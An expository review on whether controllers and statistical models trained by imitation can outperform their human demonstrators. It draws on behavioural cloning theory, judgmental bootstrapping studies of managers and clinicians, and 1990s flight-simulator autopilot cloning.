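# Can a controller trained by imitation outperform its human demonstrator under a new scoring standard?

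## What it means for a copy to outperform its demonstrator

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from records of someone else doing it. They suit tasks that people can do but would find hard to score, such as steering through traffic or answering a letter. Engineers have applied them to flight controls, cranes, robot arms, cars and chess programs. The first stage in training a modern language model is also imitation, on a very large scale, in which the model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote.

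Imitation learning aims for resemblance, so it is a little odd to ask whether the copy can outperform the original. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat the question as a common confusion, because people generally don't design imitators to beat their experts, and the exceptions in their survey add another mechanism to the copying. Still, reports of copies that beat their originals go back to statistical models of factory managers in the 1960s. Some of these reports use a scoring standard that the original people were never working to, and those need the most care.

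### Matching actions and maximising a score

A policy, or controller, is a rule that gives, for every situation, either an action or a probability for each possible action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a person who uses a keyboard to steer a simulated agent around obstacles towards a target. At each step the computer stores the situation (position, heading, nearby obstacles) and the action the person chose. The stored pairs are the demonstrations, and the person is the demonstrator.

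Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. A loss function measures the prediction error. For policies that output probabilities, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to the recorded action, which is also the loss given in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems. A confident wrong prediction therefore produces a large loss. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the average loss over the recorded pairs. It doesn't use a task score, so if the demonstrator drove into a wall, the policy is trained to do the same.

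Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy using a score. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more likely.

Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning favour different policies when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose a person meets the same situation many times and chooses move A 70% of the time, B 15% and C 15%. Under the cloning objective, a policy with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.82. A policy that chooses A more often, with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, has an average loss of about 0.97, so cloning moves the probability of A back towards 70%. If A is the right move, reinforcement learning instead raises its probability towards 100%. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cloning produces an exact copy of the demonstrator, meaning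 a policy that takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in every situation.

### Why an exact copy ties

Write η(s, a) for how often a policy finds itself in situation s and takes action a, and R(s, a) for the reward that this earns. The policy's expected score, meaning its average over many runs, is

J = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formal version, in which η has the name "occupancy measure" and later steps count for less than earlier ones. The useful feature, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, is that the calculation has two stages. The first is a count of what the policy does, and the reward plays no part in it. Only the second stage, a weighted sum, uses the reward.

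An exact copy that starts from the same situations in the same world as the demonstrator takes the same actions, and so reaches the same later situations, at the same rates. Its η therefore equals the demonstrator's. The two scores are then equal under any R, including one invented after the demonstrations end, just as two shoppers with identical baskets pay the same bill under any price list.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that most imitation methods try to match η partly because doing so guarantees the demonstrator's average score, even when nobody knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. They also stress that it guarantees only the average. Suppose a demonstrator makes two moves a day, each worth one point or nothing, and on half of all days takes the one-point move both times and on the other half takes it neither time.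 A copy that responds only to the present situation takes the one-point move half of the time, independently at each step. Both average one point a day, but the demonstrator earns at least one point on half of the days and the copy does so on three quarters of them. If the standard requires two points, the demonstrator does better, meeting it on half of the days while the copy meets it on a quarter. A standard that measures risk or steadiness, and not just total reward, can therefore give a person and a copy different scores even when their averages match, unless the copy also keeps track of what has happened so far.

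The same arithmetic applies when a data set pools recordings from several people. An exact copy then performs as if each new task were given to one of them at random. Its expected score is the average of their individual scores, so it cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for single decisions.

Their proof assumes that everyone faces the same mix of situations. Real people choose what to work on, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a copy can then outperform everyone it imitates. The paper's example is a lawyer and a cryptographer; the numbers here are invented. The lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 40% of questions about codes right, while the cryptographer gets 90% of questions about codes and 30% of legal questions right. On an exam with equal numbers of both, the lawyer scores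 65% and the cryptographer 60%. If both write the same number of answers, nine tenths of them in their own field, then the lawyer wrote nine tenths of the recorded legal answers. A copy that only reproduces the frequencies in the pooled record therefore gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of legal questions right and, by the same method, 85% of questions about codes. It scores 84.5% on the exam, higher than either person.

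The identity still holds, because the two people were also right 84.5% of the time on average on the questions they chose to answer, and the exam made them answer others too. The gain depends on the people who write most about a question also knowing most about it. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that the expert who appears more often on a question must tend to be the one who answers it better. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, suggests that the most talkative people may be the least accurate on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. On those subjects, the same copying would do worse than the average person.

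### Where a difference can come from

In the exam, the test conditions changed for the people but not for the copy. When conditions don't change, a difference in average score has to come from the copy's own errors, its way of choosing among actions, or information missing from the demonstrations.

Copying errors mostly lower the score. No trained policy is an exact copy, and a small slip can lead to a situation that the recordings never covered. *Physical AI* therefore warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned the operators of a simulated robot arm that has to place a square nut on a rod. Of 100 recordings by two inexperienced operators, 87 lasted no more than 25 seconds, but policies trained on all 100 finished within that time on 35% of their attempts. Mixing operators lowered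 success further. With 100 seconds allowed, clones of the inexperienced pair succeeded 52% of the time and clones of an experienced pair 57%, while clones of an equal mixture, with the same total number of recordings, managed 47%. Exact copies would have put the mixture's success rate between the other two. An error can help by accident if the new standard favours it. For example, a clone that stalls too often would do well on a score for saving energy.

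An engineer can also keep the learned frequencies but change how the policy uses them, for instance by having it always take the most common move. In chess and language models, the sampling temperature controls this, and lowering it makes the model take its most probable action more often. The person in the earlier example picks A 70% of the time. If A is the right move, the demonstrator and an exact copy both score 70%, while a copy that always takes the most common move scores 100%. Under a new standard that makes B right, the demonstrator and the exact copy both score 15%, and the copy that always takes the most common move scores 0%.

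Neither policy changed between the two tests, but the scoring of the demonstrator's preference for A did. Under the first standard, the 30% of moves that were not A were random errors, meaning mistakes that vary from one occasion or person to the next, so averaging removes them. Under the second, the preference for A is a systematic error, a regular mistake in the same direction, so averaging preserves it. A policy that always takes the most common move makes this mistake every time, while the demonstrator makes it 70% of the time.

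Zhang and colleagues study a demonstrator of the first kind, an expert who knows the best move but acts at random some fixed share of the time. The person in the example fits this description if 45% of their choices are random, with 15% going to each of the three moves, and the other 55% all go to A. They prove that a copy with a low enough temperature outperforms any such expert. The result depends on the random choices being spread evenly across the moves. If the expert's errors favored one wrong move often enough, that move would become the most common.

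Few new standards just replace one right answer with another. If the three moves earn partial credit, a copy that always makes the demonstrator's most common move, A, outscores an exact copy whenever A earns more than the average of B and C. This can happen even when the new standard ranks B above A. If A earns 0.6 points, B earns 1 and C earns none, the copy that always chooses A averages 0.60, while the exact copy averages 0.57.

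Taking the mean has a similar effect on numerical judgements. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 90, 104 and 112. The mean is 102, which is closer than any of the three. If a shared misconception added 20 to every estimate, the mean would miss by 22, while the best estimate would miss by only 10. Abreu and colleagues remark that non-experts often share misconceptions. When mistakes are independent, the gain can be large. In their simulation of this case, a language model learned from 100 artificial experts who each knew a fifth of the facts, and it answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer.

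The remaining source of improvement is information from outside the demonstrations, and it is the only one that dependably corrects systematic error. This information is usually the reward. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) let a learner take over from several flawed demonstrators and improve on them, which is possible because the learner observes the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from the demonstrations what score the person was pursuing, so that a policy can pursue it directly. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* that a learner must explore and gather new data to go beyond the expert. That is too strong as a general rule, since the copy that always makes the demonstrator's most common move gains 30 percentage points without any new data. The claim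 is much more plausible when the expert's mistakes are systematic, because no one could tell from a record of 70% A, 15% B and 15% C that B has become the right move.

### Better than whom?

Whether a copy outperforms its demonstrators depends on which demonstrators it is compared with. In the exam, the demonstrators averaged 62.5%, and the best one scored 65%. A stricter benchmark uses the score of the better person on each question, the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on codes, which gives 90%. The copy scored 84.5%, so it beats both the average and the best single demonstrator but falls short of the stricter benchmark. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for a win over the best single expert.

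Cunningham formalises these comparisons and adds a comparison with the average of everybody's answers. That average can be harder or easier to beat than the best individual, as the estimates of 102 and 122 show. Cunningham thinks imitation can readily beat the average person, the averaged answer and the best person by removing noise and combining specialities. To beat the best person on every question, it would need something more, such as a way of interpolating between what different people know.

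In a task with many steps, the benchmark is set for each situation instead of each question. Cheng and colleagues construct a case in which two demonstrators have the same mediocre score, yet switching between them at the right moments gives the best possible behaviour. Copying either demonstrator alone would not achieve this. Neither would a fixed blend of the two, and a blend can perform badly even if only one of its members is bad. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure their learner against the highest value that any demonstrator could reach from each situation.

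Published "human baselines" do not always distinguish between these opponents. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests on which the leading systems outscored people on six. The human baseline was an average of individual scores on one test and a majority vote on most of the others. People had often answered only a small sample of the questions the systems answered, as little as 3% in the worst case. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and systems the same items.

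### Scores the demonstrator was not pursuing

All of these benchmarks use the demonstrators' recorded behaviour. Under a new standard this is a problem, because the recorded score shows only what people earned while aiming at something else. The person who prefers A earns 15% when B becomes the right move. A copy with some extra mechanism that led it to play B 40% of the time would beat that score, but the same person might play B every time after hearing about the new standard. A claim about skill therefore requires comparing the copy with a demonstrator who knows the new standard and has had time to practise. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports a related distinction that the researcher Firestone draws between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is what the test-taker is capable of.

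Cunningham discusses one such case, in which researchers trained a language model on human ratings of summaries, and raters then preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. The raters worked from an explicit rubric, but as far as Cunningham could tell, the people who wrote the competing summaries had no incentive to satisfy it. The model's results may therefore partly reflect better summarising and partly just training towards the rubric, and the 70% figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

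The stricter comparison takes money and patience, which may be why it is uncommon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that people seem less capable than they are if they lack time, tools or a reason to try. One SuperGLUE test paid its human participants an average of $3.60 an hour, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. By contrast, *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. The researchers still had somewhat less than full practice, since they knew only the outline of the problem while they prepared, and the best of two or three attempts is not a very demanding standard.

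Some standards favour a machine even against a well-prepared opponent because they count things other than the quality of decisions, most clearly speed. Guo and colleagues scored the same robot policies under different time limits. At 25 seconds, clones of the inexperienced operators scored 35% and clones of the experienced ones scored 55%. At 100 seconds, the scores were 52% and 57%. The policies made the same decisions under both limits, so most of the apparent gap in ability was slowness. On a second task, moving a can from one bin to another, the longer limit removed only about a quarter of the gap by their measure, so slowness does not explain the whole gap on every task. Speed could also help a machine, since a clone that an engineer runs faster could overtake its slow demonstrators at a 25-second limit without making better decisions than they did.

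Consistency works in a similar way. Suppose a standard gives a point whenever two successive choices in the same situation agree. The demonstrator, who picks A 70% of the time and each of two other moves 15% of the time, choosing independently each time, gets the point on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of occasions. A copy that always picks the demonstrator's most common move gets it every time, even if A is the worst move available.

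Designers of contests between people and machines have tried to remove such advantages. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program for a commercial fighting game whose decisions were delayed by an average of 230 milliseconds to match the reaction time of professional players. With the delay, an aggressive version won 11 of 12 games against professionals, a balanced version 5 of 12 and a defensive version 5 of 10. The program learned by reinforcement rather than imitation, but the precaution applies equally to a copy.

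Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, doubt that every difference between people and programs can be equalised, since they differ in reaction speed, precision, hours of practice and mental fatigue. They conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine that was more or less a human being. They also observe that outside a game these advantages may be what the work requires. A warehouse manager who wants parts moved by noon has no particular reason to care whether the robot arm decides better than its operators did or only moves faster. A researcher who claims that the arm decides better needs to rule out speed as the explanation, by setting a time limit long enough for everybody to finish.

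## Statistical models of production managers and clinical judges

Some of the earliest imitations that researchers credited with outperforming their demonstrators were short equations for setting a factory's production and employment levels. Speed could not explain their advantage, because only the decisions counted. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Bowman (1963) developed the idea of deriving these equations from managers' past decisions rather than, as was usual, from a model of the firm's costs. He tried it on about half a dozen cases.

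The method is multiple regression. An analyst lists the quantities a manager looks at, such as forecast sales, stock on hand and the present workforce, and records the manager's decision each month. The regression gives each quantity a weight, chosen to minimise the squared error between the weighted sum and the recorded decisions. This is behavioural cloning with a very small model. The copy is inexact because the equation always gives the same answer for the same quantities, while the manager's decisions vary.

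### Good on average, but erratic

Bowman's theory is that experienced managers give about the right weight to the right things on average, and lose money mainly by straying from their own habits. It depends on costs being dish-shaped, so that a small departure from the best decision costs very little and a large one costs a lot. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, works through the case of quadratic costs. Let x* be the cheapest decision, and let any other decision X cost c(X − x*)² more. If a manager's decisions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average extra cost is

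c(μ − x*)² + cσ².

The first term is the cost of bias (systematic error), and the second is the cost of variance (random error). A rule that always chooses μ has only the first cost. Suppose the cheapest workforce is 100 people and a manager's choices average 104, with a standard deviation of 10. The extra cost is 16c + 100c, and the rule saves 86% of it. If the choices average 115, the extra cost is 225c + 100c, and the rule saves only 31%. As Remus shows, Bowman's claim that variance costs more than bias therefore holds only when the bias is less than one standard deviation.

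*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of such models, reports cost comparisons for four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. In three of the four, the rule would have improved on management's actual decisions. These comparisons were recalculations of past decisions, not trials in which a factory followed the rule.

The algebra also assumes that a manager's departures from habit are unrelated to what the month required. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, proposed three criteria that must hold for the theory to be valid, and applied them to production planning at an electronics firm. According to Armstrong, a two-variable rule, derived partly from questioning the managers, would have let the firm carry 25% less inventory while improving its service. A plan based on the managers' average behaviour did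 considerably better than their actual plans at the initial estimate stage, when they knew little about future sales. But their actual decisions were clearly better than the rule's when they later revised the estimates, because by then they had reliable information about sales of specific items. Their departures from habit at that stage were presumably responses to this information, and the rule removed them along with the random variation.

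Remus also lists practical conditions. The decision has to recur, the manager has to be past the learning stage, and the equation has to include the quantities the manager really uses.

Experiments with simulated firms broadly supported the rules. In one that Armstrong describes, 86 managers made production and workforce decisions using sales forecasts with low, medium or high error. The fitted rules outperformed the managers at all three error levels, and no manager beat the rule fitted to his or her own decisions. *Information and Decision Systems for Production Planning* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1975) compared such rules with intuition and mathematical optimisation, and its results also supported Bowman.

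The claim that managers have little bias has less support. Remus analysed the decisions of 107 students who ran competing firms in a business game. The lower-ranked teams were more erratic, as Bowman would expect, but they were also more biased. *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* (1978) reports the same pattern. This is weak evidence against Bowman's claim, which was about experienced managers, because the students were on an introductory course and their bias shrank as the game went on.

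### Twenty-nine psychologists and their equations

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied a similar question with clinical psychologists, using many more recorded judgments from each person. The psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using each patient's 11 scores on a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and each had been clearly diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine psychologists of varying experience rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

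Goldberg then fitted one linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, with a weight for each of the 11 scores. He used the true diagnoses only afterwards, to score the psychologists and the equations by the correlation between their ratings and the diagnoses, which psychologists call validity. A validity of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Goldberg's comparison was fair in two ways that many later ones were not. Each psychologist and the corresponding model used the same 11 scores, and Goldberg judged them on the outcome that the psychologists were trying to predict. If anything, the model was at a disadvantage, because it could compute only a weighted sum of the scores, and psychologists widely believed that the pattern across the scores mattered more than any such sum.

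The typical psychologist had a validity of .28, compared with .31 for the typical model. The most accurate psychologist reached .39, and the most accurate model reached .43. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were modeled on, and only one of the other four was less accurate by at least .01.

Models outperformed the psychologists they imitated much more easily than they outperformed the best psychologist. In Goldberg's rounded figures, the best psychologist had a validity of .39, and only two models clearly exceeded it. The model of that psychologist reached .42, and the most accurate model, at .43, imitated a psychologist whose own validity was .36. To get the most accurate model, one would have had to know which psychologist to imitate, and Goldberg found no dependable way to tell without the diagnoses. A psychologist's consistency was unrelated to accuracy,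 and models of psychologists who disagreed with the group were either very good or very bad.

An equation fitted and tested on the same patients might owe some of its success to quirks of those patients. Goldberg therefore fitted the equations on part of the sample and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The models won 86% of the comparisons when he fitted them on half of the patients, 79% when he used a seventh (123 patients), and 72% when he used a tenth (86 patients). The average gain stayed between .02 and .03. On the 200 profiles from the setting where the psychologists were most accurate, all 29 models won when Goldberg used every profile for fitting. When he used only 33 profiles to estimate the 11 weights, they won 62% of the time.

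### When the model beats the judge

Goldberg explained these results with the lens model equation, which the psychologists Hammond, Hursch and Todd had introduced and Tucker had put into a simpler form. The equation splits each rating into the part that a weighted sum of the scores can reproduce and a remainder. It splits the diagnosis in the same way, using the weights that best predict it. Regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the scores, so the predictable part of the rating cannot correlate with the remainder of the diagnosis, or the other way round. The judge's validity r therefore has only two components:

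r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

The symbols are all correlations:

- Re is the correlation between the diagnosis and the best weighted sum of the scores. It measures how far any linear formula could predict the diagnosis.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own model. It measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the judge's model and the best weighted sum. It is high when the judge's weights rank patients much as the right weights would.
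- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive when the judge's departures from the rule carry real information about the patient.

The model follows its own rule perfectly, so for the model Rs is 1, the second component vanishes and the validity is simply G·Re. Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives

G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

The model beats the judge when G·Re·(1−Rs) exceeds C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²). The first quantity is what the judge loses by being inconsistent. The second is what the judge gains from knowledge that a weighted sum of the scores can't express, such as an informative combination of two scores. If a linear formula could predict the diagnosis perfectly, Re would be 1, the second quantity would be zero, and the model of any inconsistent judge with positive validity would beat that judge. If the judge were perfectly consistent, both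 quantities would be zero and the two would tie.

For the typical psychologist, over all 861 patients, G was .68, Re was .46, 1−Rs was .23 and C was .08. The two square roots were .89 and .64. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by .68 × .46 × .23, or about .072, and knowledge outside the rule raised it by .08 × .89 × .64, or about .046. The difference is .026, close to the .028 that Goldberg obtained from the unrounded figures. The model lost nearly two thirds of what it gained from consistency because it ignored things that the psychologists had noticed.

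The gain is small. Squaring a validity gives the share of the variation in diagnoses that the ratings account for, which was about 8% for the typical psychologist and about 10% for the typical model. A judge's model has validity G·Re, and G cannot exceed 1, so no linear model of any psychologist could have scored above .46 on these patients. The typical model scored only .31 because it inherited systematic error in the psychologist's weights. Correcting that error would have raised validity by .15, about five times the gain from copying, but would have required the diagnoses.

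The results also varied across the seven hospital samples, with the typical model outperforming its psychologist in five of them. In a sample of 181 patients, the model did worse by .07 because the psychologists' weights were poor (G was .24) and their departures from the rule were unusually informative (C was .19). In the smallest sample, of 42 patients, the departures were misleading on average, and the model did better by .10.

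Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient into a pooled judgment and modelled that. The pooled judgment had a validity of .35 and its model .33, so modelling slightly lowered validity here. The equation shows why. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, and 1−Rs fell from .23 to .11, which left the model little to remove. It also preserved whatever the psychologists noticed in common beyond the linear rule, and C rose from .08 to .13. Inconsistency now reduced the pooled judgment's validity by about .036, while the knowledge missing from the model added about .052.

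Pooling the psychologists' judgments thus improved accuracy more than modelling a typical psychologist did, but it requires every psychologist to rate every patient. A model of the pooled judgment is .02 lower in validity but, once built, can rate new patients without the psychologists.

### Fifty-two later tasks

Psychologists came to call the method bootstrapping because it seems to let judges pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, linked the conditions for its success to data from many studies and concluded that it improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". On this view, people can apply it blindly when they have no outcomes to check it against, which is exactly when they want to use it.

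An apparent exception shows that even a simple linear model can copy a judge badly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, linear models of their judgments classified 72% correctly, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which made them poorly suited to linear models. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

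*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models, from medical diagnosis to forecasts of marathon times. It excluded studies in which the judges received feedback. On average, the models' validity was .07 higher than the judges', with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The paper counts the models as ahead on 42 of the 52 tasks, but its task-by-task figures show gains on 35, no difference to two decimals on six and losses on 11. Some of the losses were large. Clinicians and students estimating IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test beat their models by .14 to .19.

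The average gain was .03 for models of experts, about what Goldberg had found, and .12 for models of novices. The evidence that models of novices gain more is weak, though it is plausible that novices are less consistent and so leave more error for a model to remove. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of tasks for measurement error, the overall gain rose to .23 and the order reversed, with experts at .22 and novices at .17. Only one of the studies, on weather forecasting, had compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and it found no gain from the models.

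The scoring standard seemed to matter as well. The average gain was .08 when the criterion was objective, such as an actual bankruptcy or temperature, .07 when it was a test score, and .03 when it was another person's judgment. Kaufmann and Wittmann had not expected this, because people usually get quicker and clearer feedback about objective outcomes and should need a model less. Only four tasks used another person's judgment, and the interval around their average runs from −.19 to .25, so we can't conclude that the models do worse there. The gains on objective criteria do show that the models' advantage is not limited to predicting other people's judgments.

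### Whose weights?

All of these comparisons are between a judge and a model of that judge. Dawes points out that crediting the judge's expertise requires a second comparison. If the model succeeds because it extracts a sound policy from erratic behaviour, its weights should be better than weights from some other source. Dawes and Corrigan had tested this on five data sets. They put all the variables on a common scale and gave each weight the sign that common knowledge suggested, so that better test results, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, ten thousand times for each data set, and also tried making them all equal in size.

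| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

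The first row uses Goldberg's patients. In the next two rows, graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures. The fourth row covers an admissions committee, whose own score is based on only 23 students. In the last row, people learned to assign values to ellipses based on size, shape and colour. The experimenters had calculated these values from products of the features rather than a weighted sum.

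Random weights beat the judges' models in three of the five rows and came close in the other two. Equal weights beat the judges' models in all five. Equal weights also beat regression weights fitted to real outcomes in three of the four rows where that comparison is available, because a regression on a small sample fits chance patterns in the sample.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to give similar results. If two unrelated variables have equal spread, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double produce results that correlate at .80. Most of a formula's accuracy comes from including the right variables with the right signs. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In their view, experts are good at choosing the variables but poor at adding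 them up.

This weakens the usual explanation for why the models outperformed the people they imitated. In these data, a formula built without those people's recorded judgments generally did as well as the models. An analyst needed experts to choose the variables and say whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but the hundreds of recorded judgments added little.

The objection is strongest for the average judge. In Goldberg's data, equal weights scored .34. By the rounded figures, 11 of the 29 models scored higher, the best at .43, so those psychologists' weights did contain something worth copying. The pooled judgment scored .35, also slightly above equal weights. Camerer compared the two kinds of model too, but did not specify general conditions under which a judge's weights would beat equal ones.

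### Errors that the equation keeps

A regression reproduces a habit whether or not it is sound, much like the copy that always plays the demonstrator's favourite move. The oldest study of this kind is one of the clearest examples. Armstrong recounts that in the 1910s experts rated ears of corn in the spring to predict the size of the eventual crop. Hughes (1917) had experts rate 500 ears and found that they largely agreed with one another. An equation for the typical expert followed the ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear, and so did the equation. Because the experts shared this mistake, averaging more of them would not have removed it. Hughes did not report how well the experts predicted the yield, so the study can't show whether the equation beat them. The study was useful in practice because it revealed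 the mistake, so somebody could then tell the experts about it.

In another study that Armstrong cites, fifteen psychiatrists made a comparable mistake when they predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at .49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but actual assaults had almost no correlation with suspiciousness (−.03). A model of these psychiatrists would also treat suspicious patients as dangerous, and more consistently than they did.

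In most of this research the judges knew what they were predicting, but a study of the Israeli military came closer to imposing a new standard. In that study, 116 interviewers rated the general "probability of success" of 26,197 conscripts, and the researchers scored the ratings against disciplinary offences, such as desertion, over the next three years. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of .230, and the models of the interviewers had a validity of .216. Armstrong attributes the models' lower validity to a wrong rule. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, and the models did so every time. Independence may fit some ideas of success, but it does not obviously make disciplinary offences less likely.

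The lens model equation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. A badly chosen weight lowers G and so reduces the benefit of consistency, but consistency can't reduce accuracy as long as the rule has some positive validity. The interviewers could outperform the models only if C was positive, that is, if their departures from their own rule contained information about who would get into trouble. They had met the conscripts, while the models had only six ratings for each one.

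Applying a rule consistently does harm when the rule favors the wrong decisions. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising new findings. An author with such a finding is better off with unreliable reviewers, because a perfectly consistent model of them would reject the paper at every journal.

Imitating human judgments does not help when they are unrelated to the new standard. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored several features and then rated overall severity. All of the patients later died, and the severity ratings had virtually no correlation with survival time. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from modelling the pathologists' ratings at −.01. The features the doctors had scored did predict survival, but only after a researcher fitted the weights to the survival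 times.

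## Flight and crane controllers copied from human operators

In the 1990s several groups trained controllers to copy people on tasks where each action affects the next situation. A pilot who pulls too hard on the stick has to deal with a differently angled aircraft a second later, whereas a psychologist's rating of one patient does not change the next patient. Donald Michie, who coined the term behavioural cloning, worked with Bain and Hayes-Michie in 1990 on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues copied the pilots of a simulated Cessna in *Learning to Fly* (1992). In 1994 Urbančič and Bratko copied the operators of a simulated container crane, and Michie and Camacho copied the pilot of a simulated F-16.

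The researchers wanted to capture skills that people can demonstrate but can't describe. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes eight students who had up to 150 attempts each at controlling a simulated pole and cart, which they saw only as four bars on a screen. Two who had succeeded at least once tried to write their skill down as a program, but after about a week their best version still let the pole fall. One of the two later recorded 20 seconds of his own control, and a learning program turned the recordings into several controllers that worked.

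### From flight logs to autopilots

*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes the Cessna experiment in detail. Three people each flew the simulator 30 times, following the same plan. They had to take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back left towards the runway, line up, descend and land. Each time a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged the aircraft's state and the new control setting. A flight produced up to 1,000 of these events, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000.

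Pilots take time to react, at least a second when something sudden happens, so the researchers paired each action with the aircraft's state some time earlier. They also kept the three pilots' logs separate because people can fly the same plan in different ways. To hold a steady height, for example, one pilot might adjust the throttle while another keeps tilting the nose up and down.

The researchers then used a learning program called C4.5 to build decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. One tree for take-off first tests whether the nose is more than 4° above the horizon. If it is, the tree levels the stick. If it isn't, and the aircraft is moving, it pulls the stick back hard. Each of the seven stages had one tree each for the elevator, the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps, so copying one pilot took 28 trees.

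A tree grown without limits adds tests to fit accidental actions in the log. Suppose that, with the wings nearly level, a pilot centred the stick 85 times and pushed it slightly left 15 times through inattention. A large tree can pick out many of the 15 with tests that happen to fit them, such as a heading between 201° and 203°. Pruning removes those tests, and the tree then centres the stick on all 100 occasions. Sammut and colleagues pruned their trees a little at a time, testing them in the simulator, until the aircraft went out of control. They kept the smallest trees that still controlled the aircraft.

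Hand-written code recognised when each stage had ended and switched to the next set of trees. It also delayed the trees' decisions by about the pilot's reaction time, so the autopilot had no advantage in reaction speed. It set each control to the average of several recent outputs, because a real stick can't jump between positions.

### The clean-up effect

Sammut reports that the autopilot flew very smoothly and compares this to the "clean-up effect" that Michie and colleagues had found in pole balancing. A pilot's log contains many stray actions, some inconsistent and others needed only to correct an earlier lapse of attention. Pruning seems to remove these and keep the pilot's usual response. The equations for factory managers benefited from the same mechanism.

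The controllers copied from the Cessna pilots did well on smoothness, which was not part of the flight plan. The pilots' instructions covered heights, distances, headings and where to aim on the runway. A pilot who corrected a drift abruptly but reached the right height had followed them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how smoothly the same pilots could have flown if asked.

Pruning may also explain only part of the result. Sammut mentions that averaging the outputs over a longer period makes the control movements gentler, and the human pilots had no such filter on their controls. The researchers also chose how much to prune by checking whether the aircraft still flew. That check is a crude score that did not come from the recordings, so the method was not pure behavioural cloning.

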